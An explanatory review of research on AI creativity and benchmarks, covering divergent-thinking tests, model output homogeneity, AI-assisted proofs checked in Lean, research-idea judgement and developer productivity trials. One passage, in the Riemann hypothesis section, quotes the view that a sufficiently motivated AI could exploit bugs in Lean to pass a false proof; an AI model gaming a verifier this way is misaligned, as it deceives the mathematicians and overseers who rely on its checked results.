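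Fluency makes it hard to compare people with models, because people soon run out of ideas or patience and a model doesn't. Suppose the originality of a person's ideas and of a model's ideas follows the same bell curve. The best of the person's 5 ideas will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the model's 30 about 2.0, so the model will seem more original only because it had more attempts. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research up to June 2026 and found that most comparisons put models above the average person on divergent thinking. But the size of the advantage depended on how strictly researchers controlled the number of answers. It was moderate when they limited the model in advance to as many answers as people gave.

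### Two large comparisons with people

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, used DAT results from 100,000 English speakers, balanced by age and sex. Participants took the test on its website after hearing about it from the news, social media or friends, so they were probably more interested in creativity than most people. The researchers gave each model the same task 500 times, each time in a new conversation.

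In the main comparison of nine models, only OpenAI's GPT-4 beat the human average. Google's GeminiPro roughly matched that average, and the others, including Claude 3 and GPT-3.5, fell below it. GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, did clearly worse than the original. The researchers then tested a wider set of models released between January 2023 and June 2025, and several beat the human average. None reached the average score of the top half of people, let alone the top tenth.

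Jay Olson, who developed the DAT and worked on the study, told the University of Toronto that "there's a big chunk of people that can outperform them". That is true, but the group may be much smaller than half. On a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, so a model could beat three-quarters of people and still score below that average. GPT-4 did nearly that well when the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. At the highest temperature, it averaged 85.6, above 72% of people.

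The comparison also favors the people, because the researchers selected the top tenth of them by score but averaged all of each model's runs. Some of those people were probably lucky that day, and a model's top tenth of runs would also score above its average.

The other large comparison, *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026, Nature Human Behaviour), used the DAT to compare about 10,000 people from Asia, North America, Europe and Australia with about 200,000 responses from models. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), a magazine article from the university where two of the researchers work, reports that people and models both averaged about 79. People's scores ranged from around 35 to 95, but the models' scores only from 70 to 85. An early version of the study, *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), also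 found that people scored higher than models at the top of the distribution.

The narrower range of the models' scores is enough to produce that lead. Suppose people and models both average 79, with a standard deviation of 6.5 for people, which is close to what other studies have found, and 2.5 for models. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about 1 person in 22 would score above 90, but fewer than 1 model response in 100,000 would. The models would also produce hardly any very low-scoring lists.

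*Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023) found a similar pattern when it compared 256 people with three chatbots on the AUT. The chatbots did better on average, and some human ideas were poor, but the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots' best.

### Why the averages disagree

Learning from human data can't fully explain why models and people would have equal average scores. Shen told HKU Bulletin that equal averages make sense for this reason, but all the models that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tested had learned from human writing, and their averages ranged from well below the human average to above it.

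How a model ranks against people depends on which human sample it is compared with. The human average was 76.95 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024), about 79 in Shen and Uzzi's study, and 80.86 among the 26,585 people in Zhuo and colleagues' dataset. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that averages 79 is at about the 63rd percentile of Hubert and colleagues' participants but the 39th percentile of Zhuo and colleagues'. Small differences in scoring may explain some of the gap between these averages, since the studies didn't all count the same number of words.

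Studies also differ in which models they average together and how they run them. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people when it always chose the most likely next word, whereas Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that it beat 72% at the highest temperature. Prompts also affect scores. GPT-4 scored higher when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues told it to vary the words' etymology, but scores dropped significantly when Wang and colleagues told models to answer as da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs would. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and attributes their contradictions mainly to differences in method.

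### Tests of newer models

GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the newest model in Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study came out in June 2025. The ARC-AGI results show that a score can become useless as a guide to current models within a year and a half.

More recently, Zhuo and colleagues gave the DAT 700 times to each of 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi 2.6. The models ranged from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. Bigger models generally scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased.

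The published fit predicts scores from the logarithm of a model's size and the square of that logarithm, with coefficients of 11.37 and −2.87. If size is in billions of parameters, as in the researchers' list of models, the curve peaks at about 96 billion and falls by about three points between 100 billion and a trillion. But a curve of this type has to turn down somewhere, so the fit may show a decline where scores really level off. The OpenAI and Anthropic model sizes are also only estimates, because the companies don't publish them.

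Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, tested 14 earlier models on the DAT and the AUT and found no sign that newer ones were more creative. So these scores haven't jumped the way ARC-AGI scores have. One possible reason is that developers have little incentive to train models to list unrelated words. Another, which Zhuo and colleagues raise, is that training models to give answers people like may affect how varied their output is. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet. None of these studies includes the strongest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2.

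### Distance without creativity

Psychologists trust the DAT because people who do well on it also tend to do well on the AUT and several other tests of creativity and problem-solving. Cronbach and Meehl wanted this kind of evidence, but it comes from people. As the discussion of measurement invariance showed, a test can measure something different when a machine takes it.

Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, compared language models on a divergent-thinking test with a program that drew ten nouns at random from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. The usual word vectors can make rare words look more distant than they are, so they used vectors from a newer language model instead. No family of models beat the random draws at any temperature, even though picking words at random involves no creativity.

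Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had tried to rule out arbitrary lists in a different way, by asking the same models to "make a list of 10 words". Every model scored significantly higher with the DAT instructions, which shows that the models were following them but not that doing so takes creativity.

A person with a dictionary could also beat the DAT, but the instructions tell people to think of the words on their own. When someone works from memory, much of the difficulty is in getting past obvious associations, since "cat" brings "dog" to mind more easily than "gravel". The DAT may well measure that effort in people. But a model's score also depends on its temperature, a setting anyone can change without changing the model itself. Raising the temperature increased GPT-4's DAT score but not the measured creativity of its haikus.

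It would also be easy to write a short program that beat everyone on the DAT by searching the standard word vectors, which are public, for high-scoring words. The vectors allow scores of up to about 110, well above the best human scores that HKU Bulletin reports. The human lead at the top of the DAT therefore isn't evidence of a deep limit on machines. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues conclude from this lead that AI is unlikely to take over the most demanding creative jobs. They may be right, but lists of unrelated words are very weak evidence for that conclusion.

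Nakajima and colleagues also asked models to "maximize the Divergent Association Task (DAT) score" without explaining the task. At the one temperature they tried, most model families scored higher than with the normal instructions. The researchers regard this as a form of cheating, which seems harsh, because the normal instructions ask for much the same thing. The result is more useful as a sign of contamination, because a model that does well on a test when given only its name has probably read about the test in training.

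Nakajima and colleagues tried to improve on the DAT by requiring that the words also be appropriate, since psychologists usually define creativity as novelty combined with appropriateness. Their Conditional DAT gives a cue word and asks for ten words that are related to it but as different as possible from each other. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and seven others. Smaller and cheaper models generally scored higher for creativity than large ones, whose words were closer to the cue.

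That ranking partly follows from the scoring rule. A model qualifies if its words are significantly more relevant to the cues than random words are. With 539 cues, even a small difference can be significant, and every model qualified. After that, the score depends only on the distance between the words, so a model that stays close to the cue gets no credit for the extra relevance and usually scores lower. The smaller models' novelty was also closer to people's, but the human sample was only 99 lists from 11 people.

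### Do the scores carry over to stories and poems?

If the DAT measures general creative ability in models, models that do well on it should also write more creatively. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had three of the models they tested, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, write haikus, film synopses and very short stories. They scored the texts on divergent semantic integration, a measure based on the distance in meaning between a text's words. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all three kinds of writing. Human haikus and synopses scored higher than either model's.

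This is weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation that DAT scores generalise to richer tasks. Three models are too few to establish much of a relationship. The DAT and the writing measure also both reward distance between words, so they could agree because they share a method. Desai and colleagues found a similar effect, in which benchmarks with the same answer format rank models alike. The researchers also had GPT-4 rate the stories, and it ranked the models in the same order, but that order put GPT-4 itself first.

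The human lead also needs qualifying. The human haikus came from a website devoted to the form, so their writers were probably more practised than the average person who takes the DAT. These haikus also kept less strictly to the traditional subject of nature, which may have raised their scores. On another measure, of how little a text repeats itself, the models' synopses scored higher than the human ones.

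Zhuo and colleagues tested far more models, 35 in all. Each wrote plot summaries for 250 real films from the title and year, and the researchers again scored the distance between words. The gains from size shrank here too. But after adjustment for size, doing well on one task was a poor guide to doing well on the other. With that adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen models scored 5.4 points lower than OpenAI's on the DAT but half a point higher on the film plots. Anthropic's Claude models scored 2.4 points higher than OpenAI's on the DAT and half a point lower on the plots. Half a point is a fair amount on the plot task, where the standard deviation among human summaries was only 0.87.

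Across the ten families, these adjusted differences correlate at about 0.5. Without Pythia, a family of very small models that did badly at both tasks, the correlation falls to about 0.2. Ten families are too few for a precise estimate, and some models may have remembered the films' real plots. Still, if the DAT measured something that carries over to writing, we would expect a stronger correlation, especially since both scores depend on word distance.

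Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which human judges found that stories by language models passed a set of creativity tests three to ten times less often than stories by professional writers. Huang and colleagues similarly conclude that the models' advantage is specific to certain tasks, being strong on the AUT, where a short answer is enough, and weaker in storytelling. In one study they review, ChatGPT-4's interpretations of ambiguous drawings were more varied on average than people's, but raters found the human interpretations more creative.

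### The same answers again and again

GPT-4 put the word "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. In a separate check for Shen and Uzzi's study, the researchers drew 1,000 words at random from the human answers and 1,000 from the models' answers. The human sample contained 577 different words, compared with 181 in the models' sample.

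A model can repeat itself this much and still get a high average, because the DAT scores each list separately. Suppose four people write ten-word lists that have no words in common and score 70, 75, 80 and 85, while a model writes the same list four times and scores 82 each time. The model's average is higher than the people's, 82 compared with 77.5, even though it produced only ten different words and they produced 40.

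Comparing 500 runs of one model with 500 different people may be unfair, because one person who took the test 500 times and forgot each attempt would probably repeat a lot of words too. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, made a fairer comparison between different models and different people. They gave the DAT, the AUT and a word-association task to 22 models and 102 people, but kept only seven models, each from a different developer, for the main statistical tests. The models did as well as people or better on individual originality, but their answers resembled each other much more than people's did. Asking the models to be more creative increased the variety slightly, but people's answers still varied more.

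*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measured how much of the range of human answers each model covers. It compared one sample of human answers with a second human sample and with a set of answers from each model, all the same size. A human answer in the first sample counted as covered if at least one answer in the comparison set was close enough to it in meaning. For example, a model's suggestion to use a rope to "lasso cattle" covers a person's suggestion to "lasso cows and steer", but not a suggestion to wear the rope as a belt.

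| Share of human answers covered by | AUT | DAT | Harry Potter fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal sample of other people | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| A model at temperature 1.0 (average of five) | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| A model at temperature 0.3 (average of five) | 21% | 22% | 40% |

Nearly all the models' answers were of kinds that people also give, but they clustered around the common kinds. The models fell furthest short of the human sample in covering the most unusual human answers. Pooling the five models added little coverage because they mostly covered the same answers. All five were small open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest systems.

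Raising the temperature widened the models' range considerably in this study, but it didn't close the gap. It also seems to have limits in longer writing. KQED, a California public broadcaster, reports that *Artificial Hivemind*, a prize-winning paper with lead author Jiang, found that models from different companies often converged on the same metaphors, sentence structures and even punctuation, and that turning the temperature up to its maximum didn't help. *IDEAFix* (2026) found a similar limitation with prompts. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' solutions stayed similar to each other and relied heavily on digital technology. The most hopeful result for models is in research ideas, where *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) found that reasoning models explored a wider range than other models.

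Similarity among models' ideas matters little to someone who wants one good idea, but it matters more when thousands of people ask similar models for help with the same problem. Wenger and Kenett describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who used GPT-4 produced more creative stories than writers working alone, but their stories were more alike. Working with another person may preserve more variety. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, describes a Penn State study in which 72 people who worked with an AI produced more material than 68 pairs of people, but the pairs had more diverse ideas, and their advantage grew as they kept working together.

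## Do AI systems produce new ideas that hold up outside the tests?

A high score on a divergent-thinking test, such as listing ten unrelated words, doesn't show whether a model can come up with ideas that people want. Another approach is to look at what models produce outside tests, such as theorems, research proposals and molecules. By the usual definition, a product is creative if it is both new and valuable.

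In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden described three ways people come up with new ideas. They can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a poetic image. They can explore an existing style or theory and find something new within its rules, as a composer does when writing a fugue. Or they can change the rules, as nineteenth-century mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found other consistent geometries. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A child who works out unaided why there is no largest prime number has an idea that is new to the child, though Euclid had it over two thousand years ago.

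### Judging products instead of test answers

Judging AI systems by what they produce, such as mathematical proofs, avoids some of the problems with creativity tests. A proof is equally good whether a person or a model found it, so nobody has to show that a scale means the same thing for both. A model also can't have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved, although it may have read results that come close to it.

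The biggest drawback of evidence from outside the tests is that people mostly publish successes, whereas a benchmark score also counts failures. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on a single day. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) put the number at 372 in *The Mathocalypse*, and Williams (2026) put it at 706 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Either number is impressive, but a system that solved 400 problems out of 500 would be far more reliable than one that solved 400 out of 50,000. Aaronson was surprised that the release left out one well-known conjecture, and assumed that OpenAI must have tried it.

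Credit for a discovery is also hard to assign. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that the company's agents took 88 hours. He asks what counts as an AI discovery when so much human research came first. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, were already working on a rival proof.

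### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

The best-known comparison of AI and human research ideas is now mostly of historical interest, because its models date from 2024. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model and 49 experts in language processing write research proposals on the same topics. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system could look up papers, produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Then 79 experts reviewed the proposals without knowing which were the AI's. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the human ones.

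A proposal can sound novel and still lead nowhere, so the researchers ran a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 experts, who carried out the research and wrote it up. Reviewers then rated the finished projects. The ratings changed as follows:

| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
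| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. On effectiveness, the AI ideas scored 6.00 as proposals, against 4.83 for the human ideas, but 4.13 as finished projects, against 4.78. This final gap was not statistically significant when the researchers treated each idea as one data point. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI's early lead disappeared, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

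The researchers considered whether the people carrying out the ideas had changed them too much, and concluded that the problem was the ideas themselves and how reviewers judge proposals. Reviewers have to guess from a proposal whether the method will work, but in a finished project they can see the results, as well as missing comparisons and weak experiments that don't show in a proposal. The finding about reviewers probably matters more today than the finding about a 2024 model. If experts overrate untested ideas, high ratings for a newer model's proposals would be equally weak evidence that the ideas work.

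### FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is different because a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems. Mathematicians write the problems and supply the answers, and a program compares the model's answers with theirs. When the tier came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the one remaining problem that had defeated every earlier model. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

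These answers were new to the model, but the people who wrote the problems already knew them. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, had been open since 1859. In its simplest form, it limits the error in an estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a number n. If each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million. There are 78,498, so the estimate is about 130 too high. Under the hypothesis, the error is at most roughly the square root of n, here 1,000, multiplied by a factor that grows very slowly.

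On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge also guided the model as an expert through months of repeated work, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). By contrast, most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. The human contribution to the proof was therefore substantial, at least in choosing the approach, but nobody has published a breakdown of who supplied which ideas.

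Alpöge released no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted this statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
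2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Each step is valid. Lean's own checker and several others, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using several checkers in the last step matters because a bug in one is unlikely to exist in all the others. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that bugs in Lean have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a flaw. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Aaronson adds that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas people have retracted several without one.

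A Lean certificate covers only the formal version of a proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written argument. When the two differ, the theorem can be true even if the written argument is wrong. The Riemann proof had no written explanation, so this problem did not arise.

For the same reason, few people can yet say how the proof works. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version more than 200 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports that six checkers accepted the shorter version. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the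 hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements and relies on the Lean code to prove them.

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Experts had already spent months studying the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil noted that readers had used AI models to find problems in the argument. At that point, mathematicians could trust the proof Alpöge had announced but did not yet understand it, and they could follow Masullo's argument but could not yet rely on it being correct.

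### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Earlier in November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence, or PSI, had proved the conjecture that Aaronson missed in OpenAI's release. It is about polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1. The influence of a variable is the change in the polynomial's value when that variable flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses this example:

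f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02.

In 2008 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that every polynomial of this sort has at least one fairly influential variable if the polynomial's values stay between 0 and 1 and vary by a reasonable amount. "Fairly influential" means that the variable's influence is at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the polynomial's values and d is its degree, the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. This bound does not depend on the total number of variables.

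The conjecture matters because of its link to quantum computers. If a quantum computer reads its input T times before answering yes or no, its probability of saying yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential variable, then the most influential one that remains, and so on until the polynomial hardly varies and it can predict that probability. The theorem guarantees that, for most random inputs, this doesn't take exponentially more reads than the quantum computer makes. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) explains that the limit applies to reading the data, not to total computing time.

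凤凰网科技's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the formal proof and the first draft of a paper on a quantum computing conjecture. David Turturean of PSI built the research system, reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for its correctness. The system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day and later improved the result twice. The proof builds on ideas from several human mathematicians, and four researchers at Stanford had settled a special case in August.

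Lean accepted the final version, and this time people also understood it quickly. Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) cites both the Lean certificate and review by human experts as reasons to believe the proof. The same four Stanford researchers helped write a shorter explanation and told PSI that the proof extends several existing lines of work and brings everything together "in a rather magical way". In Boden's terms, that sounds like combination and exploration. The proof is also clearly new and, at least to specialists, valuable.

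Aaronson doesn't know how much PSI's software contributed compared with the model inside it. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large such a contribution can be, but PSI hasn't published a run of the model alone that would answer the question in this case.

### Did the benchmark predict the discoveries?

FrontierMath correctly indicated that AI was getting closer to proving famous conjectures, but it gave little advance warning. A model that could solve hardly any research-level problems in 2025 was unlikely to prove such conjectures, and the rise to nearly full marks was a sign that this might change. OpenAI announced its first solution to a fairly famous open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, in May 2026, four months before Astra saturated FrontierMath's Tier 4.

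People who followed AI closely did not expect the Riemann proof so soon. According to Williams, expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem (one of seven famous problems, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis) would be solved by the end of 2026. The word "further" suggests that they answered after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September, the same month Astra scored 97.6%. Williams also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

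Their caution was reasonable, given the limits of benchmarks. Each FrontierMath problem has an answer that somebody already found, whereas an open problem may be much harder or have no solution that can be found with current methods. Alpöge and Claude worked for months, far longer than anyone normally spends on a test problem. A saturated test can't distinguish a model that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis from one that couldn't.

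OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, before the same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The score was low largely because the test harness discarded the model's reasoning. Someone who saw only that score could easily have been misled into thinking the model was incapable of original work.

Earlier discoveries were probably a better guide. In October, AI had already proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that, according to Aaronson, has most of the same implications for number theory. The weaker version limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to n to roughly n^(7/8), rather than the full hypothesis's n^(1/2). The night before Alpöge's announcement, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether a full proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any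 more.

### When no program can check the idea

Lean, a proof assistant, automatically checks whether a proof is valid, so a system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works, even if its first guesses are mostly wrong. A system that proposes research projects has no such automatic check, so it needs good judgement about which ideas are worth months of work.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE*, where the task is to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near 50%, which is chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 that month.

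With only 92 pairs, these results are imprecise. If each pair counts once, 60% means about 55 correct choices, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The newer models may therefore be no worse than the older one. But the test does suggest that they haven't improved much, during a period in which mathematical ability rose enormously. The labels are also expert opinions, and Si and colleagues showed that experts can be wrong about proposals before anyone carries them out, so a model that disagreed with the experts might occasionally be right.

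Still, weak judgement would be a serious handicap, because more ideas from a better generator don't help much if nobody can tell which to pursue. Suppose that one proposal in 100 is good, and that a judge approves 60% of the good proposals and 40% of the bad ones. Only about 1.5% of the approved proposals will be good, hardly better than the 1% expected from picking at random. The figure rises to about 3.3% if the judge approves 77% of the good proposals and 23% of the bad ones, and to 100% if the judge makes no mistakes.

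*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites work in which models reviewing papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviewers. If AI systems share this bias when they judge proposals, a system that picks its own projects would tend to choose sound but unoriginal ones.

Laboratory science falls between mathematics and research proposals in how easily ideas can be checked, because experiments can test an idea but take time and money. In November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes how its general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Each protein was meant to bind to a chosen target molecule, which is often an early step towards a drug. Designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News,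 summarising a report in Nature, put the share that bound at about 11%.

An 11% success rate can be useful in a laboratory, though it would be terrible for proofs. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a team that tested 20 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that worked (1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90), although real chances vary by target. A protein that binds is still a long way from a working medicine, so its value is mostly potential. GPT-6.2 also didn't work alone, as specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

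### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require creating new ideas, not just applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

Invention is hard to score. If a test's designers already know the solution to a task, finding it shows only that the idea was new to the test-taker, which is Boden's personal kind of novelty. Otherwise, the designers need another way to recognise success. They could use human judges, though this would bring the problems that Si and colleagues found, or they could set goals that a program can check without a known solution. For example, they could ask for a bridge made from a few odd-shaped blocks and use a simulator to test whether it holds. Similarly, Lean can verify a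 proof that nobody had thought of before.

Faisal also reports the ARC Prize team's view that the year's mathematics showed AI could work exhaustively through open problems once people had formalised them, using the same abilities as in ARC-AGI-3. This seems to imply that the Riemann proof did not cross the invention gap, though it may be too early to say. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, sees most of the past 50 years of number theory in the argument, which would fit a vast combination of known ideas. But Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If the 17 million lines contain either, AI invented something important before anyone had built a benchmark for invention.

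## Do benchmark scores predict how well AI does real work?

Most paid work involves tasks such as fixing software, preparing accounts or answering customers, rather than discovering new theorems or proteins. Commentators often cite benchmark scores as evidence that AI can do these jobs too. That inference depends on external validity, the degree to which a result holds beyond the tasks, people and conditions studied. For example, even if a model does well on the Puzzle Test through real reasoning, it could still be of little use in an office.

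### How test tasks differ from jobs

In a typical programming benchmark task, the model receives some software and a description of a fault, and it succeeds if the repaired program passes a set of tests. The goal is clear, a computer can score the result in minutes, and the files contain everything the model needs. A programmer at work who receives a customer's complaint may first have to find out whether there is a fault at all, then learn why a colleague wrote the code that way years ago and persuade another team to accept the change. It can take months to find out whether the repair was good.

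Training also favours tasks that resemble tests. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for success, which is much easier when a program can check the answer. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

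### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how AI affected real work in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would probably have used AI on the tasks that suited it best, which would have made the comparison unfair.

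METR (2026) reports that the developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%.

A capable model can slow people down if checking its work takes long enough. Suppose a task takes a developer four hours by hand, and a model gets it right half the time. When the model fails, the developer does the task by hand. If prompting the model and checking the result take 15 minutes, the average time with AI is 0.25 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.25 hours. If they take two and a half hours, the average is 4.5 hours, longer than the four hours it takes by hand.

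The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's. METR began another trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

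METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and the true speed-up was likely larger. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented the 18% as an established productivity gain.

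Surveys give much higher figures. In May, METR (2026) reported that people who used AI tools estimated that the tools made them three times as fast (the median answer) and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. The developers in that trial misjudged even whether AI had helped, so users' own estimates of a threefold speed-up are weak evidence.

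Epoch AI examined the work itself, using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It asked three AI models how long an experienced developer without AI would need to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced work that the models estimated would take such a developer more than 24 hours. The models' estimates may be wrong, and the people who build Codex are presumably unusually good at using it, but a gain of this size would be hard to explain by mistaken impressions alone.

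### Tests based on paid work

Other researchers build tests out of work that people are paid to do. For GDPval, released in September 2025, OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations to turn their own work into tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same field compared a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in about 48% of comparisons. In December, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2.

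A month after GDPval's release, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index. It tests AI agents (models with software that lets them act over many steps) on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

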